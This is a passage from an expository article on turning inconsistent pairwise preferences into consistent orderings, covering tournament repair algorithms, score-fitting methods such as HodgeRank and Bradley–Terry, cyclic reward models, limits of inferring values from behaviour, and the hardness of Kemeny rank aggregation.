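When every pair has been compared, counting wins works fairly well. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved that ranking options by their number of wins contradicts at most five times as many comparisons as the best ordering does. So if some ordering fits 99% of the comparisons, the ranking by wins fits at least 95%, whereas with missing comparisons it may be computationally infeasible to find an ordering that fits even 51%. Coppersmith and colleagues also constructed tournaments where the ratio of contradicted comparisons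 comes arbitrarily close to five, however one breaks ties.

Independent errors are much less harmful than those constructions. Suppose a person compares every pair of 1,000 options and gets one answer in ten wrong. Each place down the true ordering lowers an option's expected wins by 0.8, and random errors change its wins by about 9.5 (one standard deviation). Counting wins therefore typically estimates an option's position to within about 12 places.

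The pivot algorithm, by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, has a better worst-case ratio. *Deterministic Pivoting Algorithms for Constrained Ranking and Clustering Problems* describes how it picks a random option as the pivot, divides the others into two groups based on the pivot, and repeats this within each group. For preferences, the options that beat the pivot go above it and those it beats go below.

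If B is the first pivot in the running example, A goes above it and C, D and E go below. C, D and E form a cycle, so the result is ABECD, ABCDE or ABDEC depending on the next pivot, and all three are best repairs. Starting with A, D or E also leads to a best repair. Only C is a bad first pivot, because it produces BECAD, which reverses three comparisons instead of two. The average over the five possible first pivots is 2.2 reversals.

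On average, the algorithm contradicts at most three times as many comparisons as necessary. Northwestern University's *Ordering Tournaments* uses the algorithm to teach charging arguments, which bound a total by assigning each piece of it to a part of the input. The algorithm contradicts a preference for X over Y only if the pivot is a third option Z such that Y beats Z and Z beats X, which makes the three a cyclic triple. While all three are in the same group, each is equally likely to be the next pivot, so each of their three comparisons is equally likely to be the one contradicted.

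Let $p_t$ be the probability that the algorithm contradicts a comparison because of triple $t$. The expected number of contradictions is then $\sum_t p_t$, and each comparison in triple $t$ has a $p_t/3$ chance of being contradicted because of $t$. The algorithm can contradict a comparison only once, so for each comparison these chances add up to at most 1 over all triples containing it. Every repair contains at least one comparison from each cyclic triple, so it must have at least $\sum_t p_t/3$ comparisons. In the running example, $p_t$ is 0.8 for ABC, 0.8 for CDE and 0.6 for ACE, which add up to the 2.2 above.

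Adding linear programming reduces the ratio to 2.5. In *How to Rank with Few Errors*, Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2007) give, for every fixed $\lambda > 0$, a polynomial-time algorithm whose expected number of reversals is at most $1+\lambda$ times the minimum. Such a family of algorithms is called a polynomial-time approximation scheme.

The scheme starts with an ordering with a constant ratio, such as the ranking by wins, and moves single options to better places until no such move helps. With the ranking by wins, these steps reproduce a heuristic that Slater and Alway published in 1961. An older algorithm can find an ordering within $\beta n^2$ reversals of the best, for any constant $\beta$. This is good enough if the best ordering needs a number of reversals proportional to $n^2$. If the best ordering needs far fewer, the current ordering must already be similar to it, so the scheme cuts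 the current ordering at a random point in its middle third and treats each part separately. At every level, it compares the older algorithm's ordering with the one produced by cutting and keeps the better one.

A cut may put an option on the wrong side, which could in principle add many reversals. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy explain why it usually doesn't. Suppose the current ordering ranks X 600th and the best ordering ranks it first. Moving X to the top doesn't improve the current ordering, and moving it down to 600th doesn't improve the best one. Since X passes mostly the same options in both moves, it must beat about half of them and lose to the rest, so its position makes little difference.

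The 2007 scheme is a theoretical result, and only its single-option moves are worth using in practice. For a target of 10%, $\beta$ is about $10^{-111}$. An error of $\beta n^2$ is then less than one reversal for any tournament with fewer than $10^{55}$ options, so the older algorithm would have to find the exact optimum.

The scheme also applies to weighted data, such as the share of times a person chose A over B, as long as the two weights for each pair add up to at least some fixed constant. Pairs that were never compared don't meet this condition. One could give them a weight of ½ in each direction, but with 1,000 options and 5,000 actual comparisons, the 494,500 missing pairs would add 247,250 to the total weight of the comparisons that any ordering contradicts. A 10% error on that total is about 24,700, which is more than the number of actual comparisons.

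### Exact repair when few comparisons are wrong

Small sets of options are not a problem, because a computer can build up the best ordering from smaller sets instead of trying every ordering. Let $f(S)$ be the smallest number of contradictions in any ordering of the set $S$. If $x$ comes last, the ordering contradicts every comparison that $x$ wins against other members of $S$, so

$$f(S) = \min_{x \in S} \big[\, f(S \setminus \{x\}) + \text{wins of } x \text{ within } S \,\big].$$

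Twenty options have about a million subsets, which a computer can process in seconds. Forty options have about $10^{12}$, and memory becomes a problem before running time does.

For larger tournaments, the difficulty depends on the number $k$ of comparisons that need reversing. *Faster FAST (Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (Feige, 2009) gives an algorithm with running time $2^{O(\sqrt{k})} n^{O(1)}$, which is polynomial if $k$ is at most a constant times $(\log n)^2$. *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* (2010) develops related algorithms for tournaments and for combining several rankings. *A Quadratic Vertex Kernel and a Subexponential Algorithm for Subset-FAST* (2025) studies the case where a developer only needs to remove cycles that pass through certain options, and the exponential part of the running time it gives is still $2^{O(\sqrt{k})}$.

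Improving the method for small sets shows where the square root comes from. The ranking by wins contradicts at most $5k$ comparisons, and the best ordering contradicts $k$. Whenever the two disagree about a pair, one of them contradicts the person's answer, so they disagree about at most $6k$ pairs. The recurrence therefore needs to consider only sets $S$ that form the top part of an ordering that disagrees with the ranking by wins about at most $6k$ pairs. For each member of $S$, some number of non-members rank above it by wins. These counts determine $S$ once its size is known, and they add up to at most $6k$. The number of ways to write $6k$ as a sum of whole numbers, ignoring their order, grows only as $2^{O(\sqrt{k})}$.

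For the person who compares fifty options and makes 12 mistakes, this leaves at most roughly 40 million sets of each size, or two billion in total, instead of $10^{15}$, so the computation is feasible. But a person who gets a tenth of the comparisons among 1,000 options wrong makes about 50,000 mistakes, and the algorithm then cannot find the exact optimum in any practical amount of time.

Two simple rules can shrink a tournament before the search starts. If a comparison lies on more than $k$ cyclic triples, any repair with $k$ reversals must reverse it, because the triples share no other comparison and would otherwise each need a separate reversal. If an option is on no cyclic triple, everything that beats it also beats everything it beats, so its place is fixed and the search can leave it out. Every remaining option belongs to a triple with a reversed comparison. Each of the $k$ reversed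 comparisons has two ends and lies on at most $k$ triples, each of which adds one more option, so at most $k^2 + 2k$ options remain. With 12 reversals among 1,000 options, at most 168 remain. A more elaborate method reduces this limit to slightly more than $2k$.

Sometimes $k$ is large but most of the reversals are easy to account for. *Parameterizing edge modification problems above lower bounds* starts with small groups of options, chosen so that no comparison belongs to more than one group, and adds up the reversals each group needs by itself. The exponential part of its algorithm's running time depends on how far the smallest repair exceeds that total and on the most reversals any one group needs. In the running example, the groups ABC and CDE account for both reversals, so the excess is zero.

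The exact optimum can be found in polynomial time if the cycles have a restricted structure. Song and colleagues give an algorithm for tournaments that contain none of four specific patterns, and it also handles weights. It takes on the order of $n^9$ steps for $n$ options, or $10^{18}$ for a hundred.

### Many best repairs

niplav defines repair for any comparison graph, including graphs with missing pairs and ties. The aim is to turn the graph into a complete ordering with as few edits as possible, where an edit adds or removes one arrow. niplav proves that the best results are exactly those one gets by removing a minimum feedback arc set and then completing the remaining comparisons in any consistent way. Reversing an arrow takes two edits, so a fast method for finding even one best result would also solve Slater's problem. This form of repair is therefore NP-hard.

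Giving removals more weight than additions, on the grounds that a removal overrides something the person said, would not change which repairs are best. In an earlier draft by niplav, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a commenter suggested weighting removals 1.5 times as heavily. But a complete ordering of $n$ options has $n(n-1)/2$ arrows, so each removal from a given graph requires exactly one further addition, and any fixed weights lead to the same best repairs. Weights only matter if they differ between comparisons, for instance because the person was more certain about some than others.

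The best repair is often not unique. niplav calls the number of best repairs the graph's confusion, which is five for the running example. A graph of $n$ options with no comparisons has the maximum confusion, $n!$, because every ordering requires the same number of additions. niplav found that half of all directed graphs on two options have a unique best repair, and that the share falls to 28% for three options, 16% for four and 10% for five. niplav conjectures that the average confusion grows without limit as graphs get larger, but has not proved it. These figures weight every possible graph equally, but graphs from real preferences should usually be less ambiguous.

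Even a complete set of comparisons may not have a unique best repair. For example, thirty options could form ten groups of three, where each group is a cycle and every option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one. Each cycle needs one reversal, and any of its three comparisons will do, so this tournament has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ best repairs.

All of these repairs at least keep the groups in order. More generally, niplav proves that if every option in one set strictly beats every option outside it, every best repair keeps the whole set on top. Otherwise, some option from outside the set would come immediately above one from inside it, and swapping the two would fix a comparison without affecting any other.

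### Preserving every coherent part

Someone whose preferences about food are incoherent may still have coherent preferences about fruit, and it is reasonable to want a repair to preserve those. niplav calls a group of options a maximal coherent part if every pair in it has a comparison, the comparisons contain no cycle, and adding any other option would break one of these conditions. The running example has four: A, B, D and E; B, E and C; B, C and D; and C, A and D. No single repair can preserve them all, since together they include all three comparisons in the cycle ABC. niplav therefore requires only that a method return a set of orderings in which each maximal coherent part survives at least once. The five best repairs of the running example satisfy this.

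In other graphs, the best repairs do not preserve every maximal coherent part. Suppose a person prefers D to C, prefers C to both A and B, and prefers both of those to D, but has never compared A with B. Reversing "D over C" breaks both cycles, and any other repair needs at least two reversals. The best repair therefore reverses that comparison, although C and D by themselves form a maximal coherent part. HodgeRank, a fast method that fits a score to every option, also fails niplav's requirement. This may not count against either method, because a comparison that conflicts with so many others may well be a mistake.

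niplav also proves that no polynomial-time method can meet the requirement for every graph. The proof uses the stacked triples described above, but with $n$ groups. In group $i$, the person prefers $\alpha_i$ to $\beta_i$, $\beta_i$ to $\gamma_i$, and $\gamma_i$ to $\alpha_i$. A coherent part can't contain a whole group, since that would be a cycle. If it contains fewer than two options from some group, one can add another without creating a cycle. A maximal coherent part therefore has exactly two options from each group, which amounts to choosing one of the group's three comparisons. With $n$ groups there are $3^n$ such parts.

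Any single ordering contradicts at least one comparison in every group and so agrees with at most two. It can preserve at most $2^n$ of the parts. Preserving all of them therefore takes at least

$$\frac{3^n}{2^n} = 1.5^n$$

orderings. For 30 options in ten groups, that is at least 58 orderings. For 300 options in a hundred groups, it is more than $4 \times 10^{17}$, and merely writing them down would take too long.

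This argument only applies to methods that write out their orderings one by one. niplav points out that the coherent parts of the stacked triples can be described briefly, by listing the three comparisons in each group and allowing an independent choice from each list. The output can be just as short. The order $\alpha_i, \beta_i, \gamma_i$ preserves two of the comparisons in group $i$, and $\gamma_i, \alpha_i, \beta_i$ preserves the third. Allowing either order in each group describes, with only $2n$ short lists, $2^n$ complete orderings that together preserve every part. niplav suspects that other graphs have no such compact description, but has not found an example.

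If a description may include a procedure for generating orderings, every graph has a compact description that meets niplav's requirement alone. Given any coherent part, a computer can put its options in the order that part implies and add the remaining options at the end. It can also find a maximal part quickly, by going through the options once and keeping each one that leaves the part coherent. The original graph and this procedure together compactly describe a set of orderings that preserves every maximal part. However, the resulting orderings may contradict far more comparisons than necessary, and the learner still has to choose one of them. If the orderings must also be smallest repairs, a compact format doesn't help, because finding even one is NP-hard.

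## Repairing by fitting a score to every option

Minimum-deletion repair is hard because it must either keep or delete each comparison. Scoring methods avoid this choice by giving each option a number and using the differences between the numbers to approximate the comparisons, though some comparisons will fit badly. Finding the best numbers is a smooth optimisation problem solvable in polynomial time, and developers train reward models in much the same way.

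### HodgeRank

Let $Y_{ij}$ measure how strongly a person prefers option $i$ to option $j$, with $Y_{ji} = -Y_{ij}$. For a single choice, it is 1 if the person picked $i$ and −1 if they picked $j$. Ratings or repeated choices give finer values. HodgeRank, a method from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), gives option $i$ a score $s_i$ and chooses the scores that minimise

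$$\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j - Y_{ij})^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times the person compared $i$ with $j$. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero gives one linear equation per option:

$$\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j) = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,Y_{ij}.$$

Solving $n$ such equations takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, or about a billion for 1,000 options. Only differences between scores matter, so one can require the scores to add up to zero. If the person compared every pair once, the left-hand side is then simply $n s_i$, and each score is the option's wins minus its losses, divided by $n$. (This is a version of the Borda count, an old voting rule.)

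In the running example, A's three wins and one loss give it a score of 0.4. B has the same score, C has 0, and D and E have −0.4. The smallest repairs put C anywhere from first to last, but the scores put it in the middle. A and B tie even though the person preferred A to B.

Large misfits also suggest which questions to ask again. The scores imply that A is better than C by 0.4, but the person preferred C by 1, a misfit of 1.4. "E over C" has the same misfit, and no other comparison has a misfit above 1. Reversing only these two comparisons gives the order A, B, C, D, E, one of the five smallest repairs, though HodgeRank isn't guaranteed to find a smallest repair in general.

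For a pure cycle of three options, HodgeRank gives all three a score of zero, which treats them as equally good. Minimum-deletion repair keeps two of the three preferences but has to choose arbitrarily which one to delete. HodgeRank avoids that choice but gives up all three preferences.

### How much the scores explain

The misfits form the cyclic component, the part of the data that no scores can reproduce. The misfits at each option add up to zero, so this component consists entirely of cycles. The sum of the squared preferences equals the sum of the squared score differences plus the sum of the squared misfits. In the running example, the squared preferences for the ten comparisons sum to 10, of which the score differences account for 3.2 (32%) and the misfits for 6.8.

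That sounds worse than it is, because even five perfectly ordered options reach only 80%. Scores that put A above B by 1 and B above C by 1 must put A above C by 2, but a yes-or-no answer records every preference as 1. For $n$ perfectly ordered options the share is $2(n+1)/(3n)$, which approaches two thirds as $n$ grows. Answers chosen by coin toss average $2/n$, which is 40% for five options and 4% for fifty.

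So the draft answers score below the average for answers chosen by coin toss. In a full tournament, the share depends only on the number of cyclic triples, and each triple lowers it by 16 percentage points when there are five options. The example has three cyclic triples, and 53% of all tournaments on five options have at least that many. The pattern of A and B ahead of D and E is therefore weaker evidence of an underlying order than it looks.

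HodgeRank adds more when preferences vary in strength or some comparisons are missing. Jiang and colleagues split the cyclic component into a local part, made up of cycles of three, and a harmonic part, which appears only in longer loops. If the local part dominates, the order of neighbouring options may be unreliable while the coarse order is sound. In their example, food lovers' collective preferences may be cyclic among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still rank the second group above the first. Separating the two parts takes more computation than finding the scores, up to the order of $n^9$ steps, because the calculation has one unknown for every triple.

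The choice of comparisons affects how well HodgeRank handles errors. Perotti (2025), in *Analysis of the inference of ratings and rankings in complex networks*, simulated options with known scores and added random errors to the comparisons. The method recovered the true ranking perfectly only while these errors were below a certain size. When each option was compared only with its neighbours in the true order, errors in the estimated scores accumulated, growing roughly with the square root of the number of options. Rerouting comparisons to random pairs reduced the errors in the scores. At one noise level, the average error fell from about 16 to under 4 when all the comparisons were rerouted, and on Perotti's fitted curve, rerouting less than 1% of them was enough for half of that reduction.

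### The Bradley–Terry model

Least squares treats the answers as measurements of a difference. The Bradley–Terry model treats them as random choices, with a probability of $1/(1+e^{-(r_i - r_j)})$ that the person picks $i$ over $j$. The scores that make the recorded choices most likely are those that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})}\right).$$

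This is called the logistic loss. Each term is a convex function of the difference between two scores, so the sum is also convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, and an algorithm that keeps moving downhill will approach the lowest possible value. This holds if every option has its own score or if scores are weighted sums of known features. A reward model computes its scores with a neural network, and the loss is not convex in the network's weights, so its training has no such guarantee.

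At the minimum, each option's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number, so the ranking follows the win counts in a full tournament. If $i$ has a higher score than $j$, then $i$ has a better chance than $j$ against every third option and a better than even chance against $j$ itself. Its expected wins, and therefore its actual wins, must be higher. In the running example, the scores are about 1.01 for A and B, 0 for C, and −1.01 for D and E. The model gives A a 73% chance against C, although the person chose C over A.

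With full data, Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank therefore both rank options by wins, so both have that ranking's approximation ratio of five. With missing comparisons, neither can have a constant ratio unless P = NP. Guruswami and colleagues showed that this limit applies to every polynomial-time method if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and the conjecture has since been proved.

Finite Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the comparison graph is strongly connected. If the person had preferred C to E, E would have lost every comparison, and lowering its score further would always improve the fit. Scores also diverge whenever one group of options never loses to the rest. In a strongly connected graph, moving any two groups' scores further apart eventually makes some recorded choice extremely unlikely, which keeps the scores finite.

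A perfectly coherent person's choices have no finite best-fitting scores. The model infers the size of a preference from how often people choose the other way, and this person never does. Developers usually deal with this by penalising large scores or stopping the training early, but the sizes of the gaps between scores then depend on the penalty or the stopping time as well as on the person.

### What a single score discards

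People may also choose inconsistently between two options because the difference is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with log odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing $i$ divided by the chance of choosing $j$. Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds equal the difference in scores. Xing instead assumes

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R_i - R_j).$$

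Here $R_i$ is the value the person would give option $i$ after careful thought, $\beta_{ij}$ is the attention they pay when comparing options $i$ and $j$, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as picking the answer shown first.

Scores can reproduce such choices exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. This condition is much stricter than having no preference cycles. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to spot next to B. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, so minimum-deletion repair would change nothing. But with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, B wins more often in total than A, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

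When log odds are small, Bradley–Terry scores are approximately HodgeRank scores fitted to the log odds, so the cyclic component is what the model throws away. Xing proves that the best scores then lose, per answer, about

$$\frac{1}{8} \sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij} \left(\ell^{\text{cyc}}_{ij}\right)^2$$

units of information, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ and $\ell^{\text{cyc}}$ is the cyclic component of the log odds. The factor comes from the fact that, near even odds, an error of $d$ in the log odds costs $d^2/8$. (One unit is about 1.44 bits.) The formula also worked fairly well on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. It predicted a loss of 0.0038 bits per vote, and the actual loss was 0.0034.

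The ranking can be wrong even when little information is lost. In the example with three options, the best scores lose only about 0.06 bits per answer, but the wrong option still comes first.

The scores can also be wrong when the cyclic component is zero. If people habitually favour familiar formats, and this habit adds a fixed amount to each answer's appeal, Bradley–Terry scores can fit the choices perfectly and include the habit in the reward. Xing shows that if the defaults are unrestricted, any values $R_i$ fit the same choice probabilities. Even without defaults, an equal split could mean that two options are equally good or that nobody noticed a large difference. The number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows at least in proportion to $1/(\beta\delta)^2$, where $\delta$ is the difference in value, so halving attention $\beta$ quadruples this minimum.

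### Why the choice of loss matters

Fitting scores is easy only for some definitions of a good fit. Suppose a learner knows the features of each option, such as the rent and floor area of a flat, and looks for a linear utility function, which is a weighted sum of those features. If some weights fit every comparison, linear programming finds them in polynomial time. If none do, the natural goal is to violate as few comparisons as possible. Computer scientists call this agnostic learning because it assumes nothing about where the contradictions come from.

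Finding the best weights is at least as hard as minimum-deletion repair. If every option has a feature of its own, the weights can produce any scores at all, and the best weights give the ordering that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Approximating the best fit is also hard. In 2006, Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra, and independently Vitaly Feldman and co-authors, proved that even if some weights fit 99% of the data, finding weights that fit 51% is NP-hard. The same holds if 99% is replaced by any share below 100%, and 51% by any share above 50%. Their theorems concern examples labelled yes or no, but each such example is equivalent to a comparison with a fixed baseline option.

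The problem is hard only when there are many features. With $d$ features and $m$ comparisons, the number of sets of comparisons that some choice of weights can satisfy grows only as $m^{d-1}$. A computer can check all of these sets when there are two or three features, but not when there are hundreds.

Minimising the logistic loss over the same weights is a convex problem and easy to solve, but the solution may not minimise the number of violated comparisons, because the loss grows with the size of a violation. Suppose floor area is the only feature. In nine comparisons, a person prefers a flat that is one square metre larger, and in the tenth, perhaps by mistake, a flat that is 20 square metres smaller. A positive weight on area violates only the tenth comparison, but the logistic fit gives area a negative weight and violates the other nine. This is because, at a weight of zero, each comparison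 contributes to the gradient in proportion to its difference in area, and the tenth difference of 20 square metres outweighs the other nine, which total 9.

If people choose as the logistic model assumes, such an answer is extremely rare and the fit approaches the true weights as data accumulate. Problems arise from errors that the model does not account for, including deliberate ones. Learning is still feasible under some assumptions that are weaker than the logistic model but still limit the errors. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that a learner can efficiently predict a person's future choices when the answers have no errors. It can also do so under Tsybakov noise, which limits how many comparisons come close to a coin toss, if the options are distributed regularly enough.

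Predicting choices is easier than finding the weights. Ge and colleagues show that for many distributions of options, a learner that cannot choose its comparisons cannot recover the weights even approximately, although every answer is correct. This is because many different weights may agree on all the pairs that are likely to come up. A learner that chooses its own questions can ask about the trade-offs on which the remaining candidate weights disagree. For this kind of learner, Ge and colleagues give efficient algorithms that recover the weights, with or without noise in the answers.

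### Models that keep the cyclic component

Developers can also keep the cycles and use a richer model than a single score. A language model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer can represent any cycle, but ranking $K$ answers this way takes on the order of $K^2$ evaluations. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, needs only $K$. It gives each answer a list of numbers, and a simple formula then compares any two lists. With two numbers $(a_i, b_i)$ per answer, the log odds of preferring $i$ to $j$ are

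$$a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

If $b$ is the same for every answer, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If three answers are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time, which makes a cycle. Longer lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences among a given number of answers. On test data constructed to be cyclic, the model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. The model also did better than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a general test of reward models.

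Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that when each answer is represented by two numbers, it can only beat answers within the half-circle on one side of it. Three answers in a cycle never fit in a half-circle, so no fourth answer can beat all three. Longer lists of numbers make this possible for some cycles, but for every fixed length there are cycles that no other answer can beat in full. This is a weakness because a safe and correct answer should be able to beat three bad ones even if people's preferences among the bad ones form a cycle.

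Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part. An answer with a high enough score then beats every member of a cycle, regardless of the cyclic part. The table gives average accuracies on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four answers. Huang and colleagues built the reward models on two small language models. Where they tried two list lengths, the table gives the better result.

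| Reward model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The gains over Bradley–Terry are small, at 1.7 and 0.9 percentage points, and it isn't clear that they come from modelling cycles, because a benchmark with a known best answer mostly tests ordering. Removing one of the hybrid model's constraints raised its accuracy on Llama with the longer lists to 71.3%, above the full model. The theory requires the cyclic vectors to average zero, but in a trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part probably contains some of the ordinary ranking.

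The results on constructed data are more convincing. When one answer beat three others that formed a cycle, both models first learned to recognise the winner, reaching about 75% accuracy, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid model finished the first stage sooner and reached a higher final accuracy. The General Preference Model with two numbers per answer never learned the cycle.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives a Bayesian version for smaller data sets. The model assumes cycles are weak unless there is evidence otherwise, and it estimates the probability that the options can be ranked. It also lets known features of a pair account for part of a cycle. This could help a learner identify cycles that come from a change of motive, if the motive depends on something the developer has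 recorded.

Modeling cyclic preferences does not by itself repair them. If every available answer loses to another, the learner still needs a rule for choosing one, such as a mixed strategy, as in Nash learning.

### Separating preferences from biases

Every method so far assumes something about how people err. Minimum-deletion repair assumes that errors are rare, and Bradley–Terry assumes that people choose the better option more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we cannot learn how people err from their behaviour, even with unlimited data and computing power.

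A policy $\pi$ lists what a person does in every situation. A reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A learner that knows $\pi$ completely must find a planner and a reward function with $p(R) = \pi$. But every reward function fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. Without further assumptions, the learner can't rule out a loss of value at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

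Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- The person values nothing and acts as they do regardless.
- The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and does it.
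- The person values not doing what they do, and always picks the worst action.

A realistic account of someone's values and biases needs far more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for wine or for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to be more complex than the absurd ones, though they argue for this informally and state it as a conjecture. Their result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour at almost the same complexity, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person who wants something from a person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer happens to have the shortest description.)

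In the reversed account, the person comparing draft answers prefers the worse draft and always chooses against their own wishes. The learner already has complete information about what the person would do, so neither a faster computer nor a proof that P equals NP would help rule out this account.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of value learning. People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A developer could build in a small set of these and infer the rest from data. This seems like the right response, although Armstrong and Mindermann note that such judgments vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

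One approach is to model known biases explicitly. As niplav recounts, Evans and colleagues used Bayesian inference to estimate the preferences of simulated agents with hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs, and got results similar to people's estimates. But even the right model of a bias may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters does not contain enough information to determine which policy would be best for them.

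Another approach is to learn the biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases and the rewards in separate steps in 2019 and ran into significant practical difficulties. No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate ask how wrong a model can be before the inferred rewards become misleading, and derive exact conditions for the standard models. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but better models reduced them. If that holds generally, developers can make progress without a complete theory of human irrationality.

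Measurements other than choices could narrow the possibilities. In an experiment that Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time contained 0.035 bits. Response times could therefore help to distinguish a near tie from a large difference that people failed to notice, but this requires an assumption about why people hesitate.

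Experiments also help with a different ambiguity, which is that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability always fits behaviour perfectly, but may give wrong predictions in a new environment. Observing the same people in several environments can rule out such rewards if one already knows how people plan. It can't settle how they plan, because an absurd planner can fit behaviour in every environment. Some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits, so a learner that only has to predict those choices can leave the ambiguity unresolved. The ambiguity does have to be resolved if the learner is supposed to help people get what they want, including when they would choose badly.

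## Combining the orderings of many people

Developers usually pool the judgments of many raters, and the pooled preferences can be incoherent even if every rater is coherent. Suppose seven raters rank three answers. Three rank them A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > A > B. The group then prefers A to B by 5 votes to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. This is called a Condorcet cycle. It reflects real disagreement, so asking the raters again may well produce the same cycle.

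No voting rule avoids every problem of this kind. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) lists the conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow set in 1951. A rule should turn any set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking, follow unanimous preferences, and order A and B based only on how individuals order A and B. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, which always copies the same person's ranking, satisfies all of these conditions, so no amount of computing power can find a non-dictatorial rule that does.

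Five rules that give up one condition or another produce these results for the seven raters:

| Rule | Definition | Result | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | The ordering that disagrees with the fewest pairwise judgments | A, B, C | NP-hard |
| Dodgson | The option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbours in the raters' rankings to beat every other option by majority | A | NP-hard |
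| Young | The option that beats every other by majority after leaving out the fewest raters | A | NP-hard |
| Borda | The ordering by number of pairwise judgments won | A, B, C | Polynomial |
| Maximal lottery | A probability distribution over options that no other option or distribution beats by majority on average | A 3/7, B 1/7, C 3/7 | Polynomial |

### Kemeny rankings with three raters

The seven raters make 21 pairwise judgments. The order ABC matches 13 of them, BCA and CAB match 11 each, and no other order matches more than 10.

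Finding a Kemeny ranking is a weighted version of repairing a comparison graph. Any ordering must disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which gives a minimum of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 disagreements here. Overriding a majority adds its margin to this total. The majority for C over A has the smallest margin, one vote, so overriding it breaks the cycle with the fewest added disagreements. The resulting ordering, ABC, has eight disagreements.

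A few coherent raters can produce only some of the possible majority graphs, so a hardness proof for large groups may not apply to small ones. Finding a Kemeny ranking is easy with two raters, because each rater's own ranking is one. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard with four raters, and asked whether it is also hard with three. Odd numbers are harder to analyse because ties are impossible and the majority graph is a tournament. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) proved hardness for seven raters, which left the cases of three and five open.

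*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, July 2026) proves that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for three raters, and *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves the same result independently. Adding two raters with exactly opposite rankings changes no majority margin, so the rule is also NP-hard for five raters, seven raters and every larger odd number. Kemeny's rule is now known to be NP-hard for every fixed number of raters from three upwards.

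Peters starts from Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point becomes a block of options with exactly two best internal orders, one for each group. Each link becomes two further options. Placing the first adds a smaller penalty if the link has an end in the first group, and placing the second adds a smaller penalty if the link has an end in the second group. Both penalties are smaller only if the link runs between the groups, so the best ranking gives the best division. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction, and Peters simplified it with the help of AI models and checked it in Lean.

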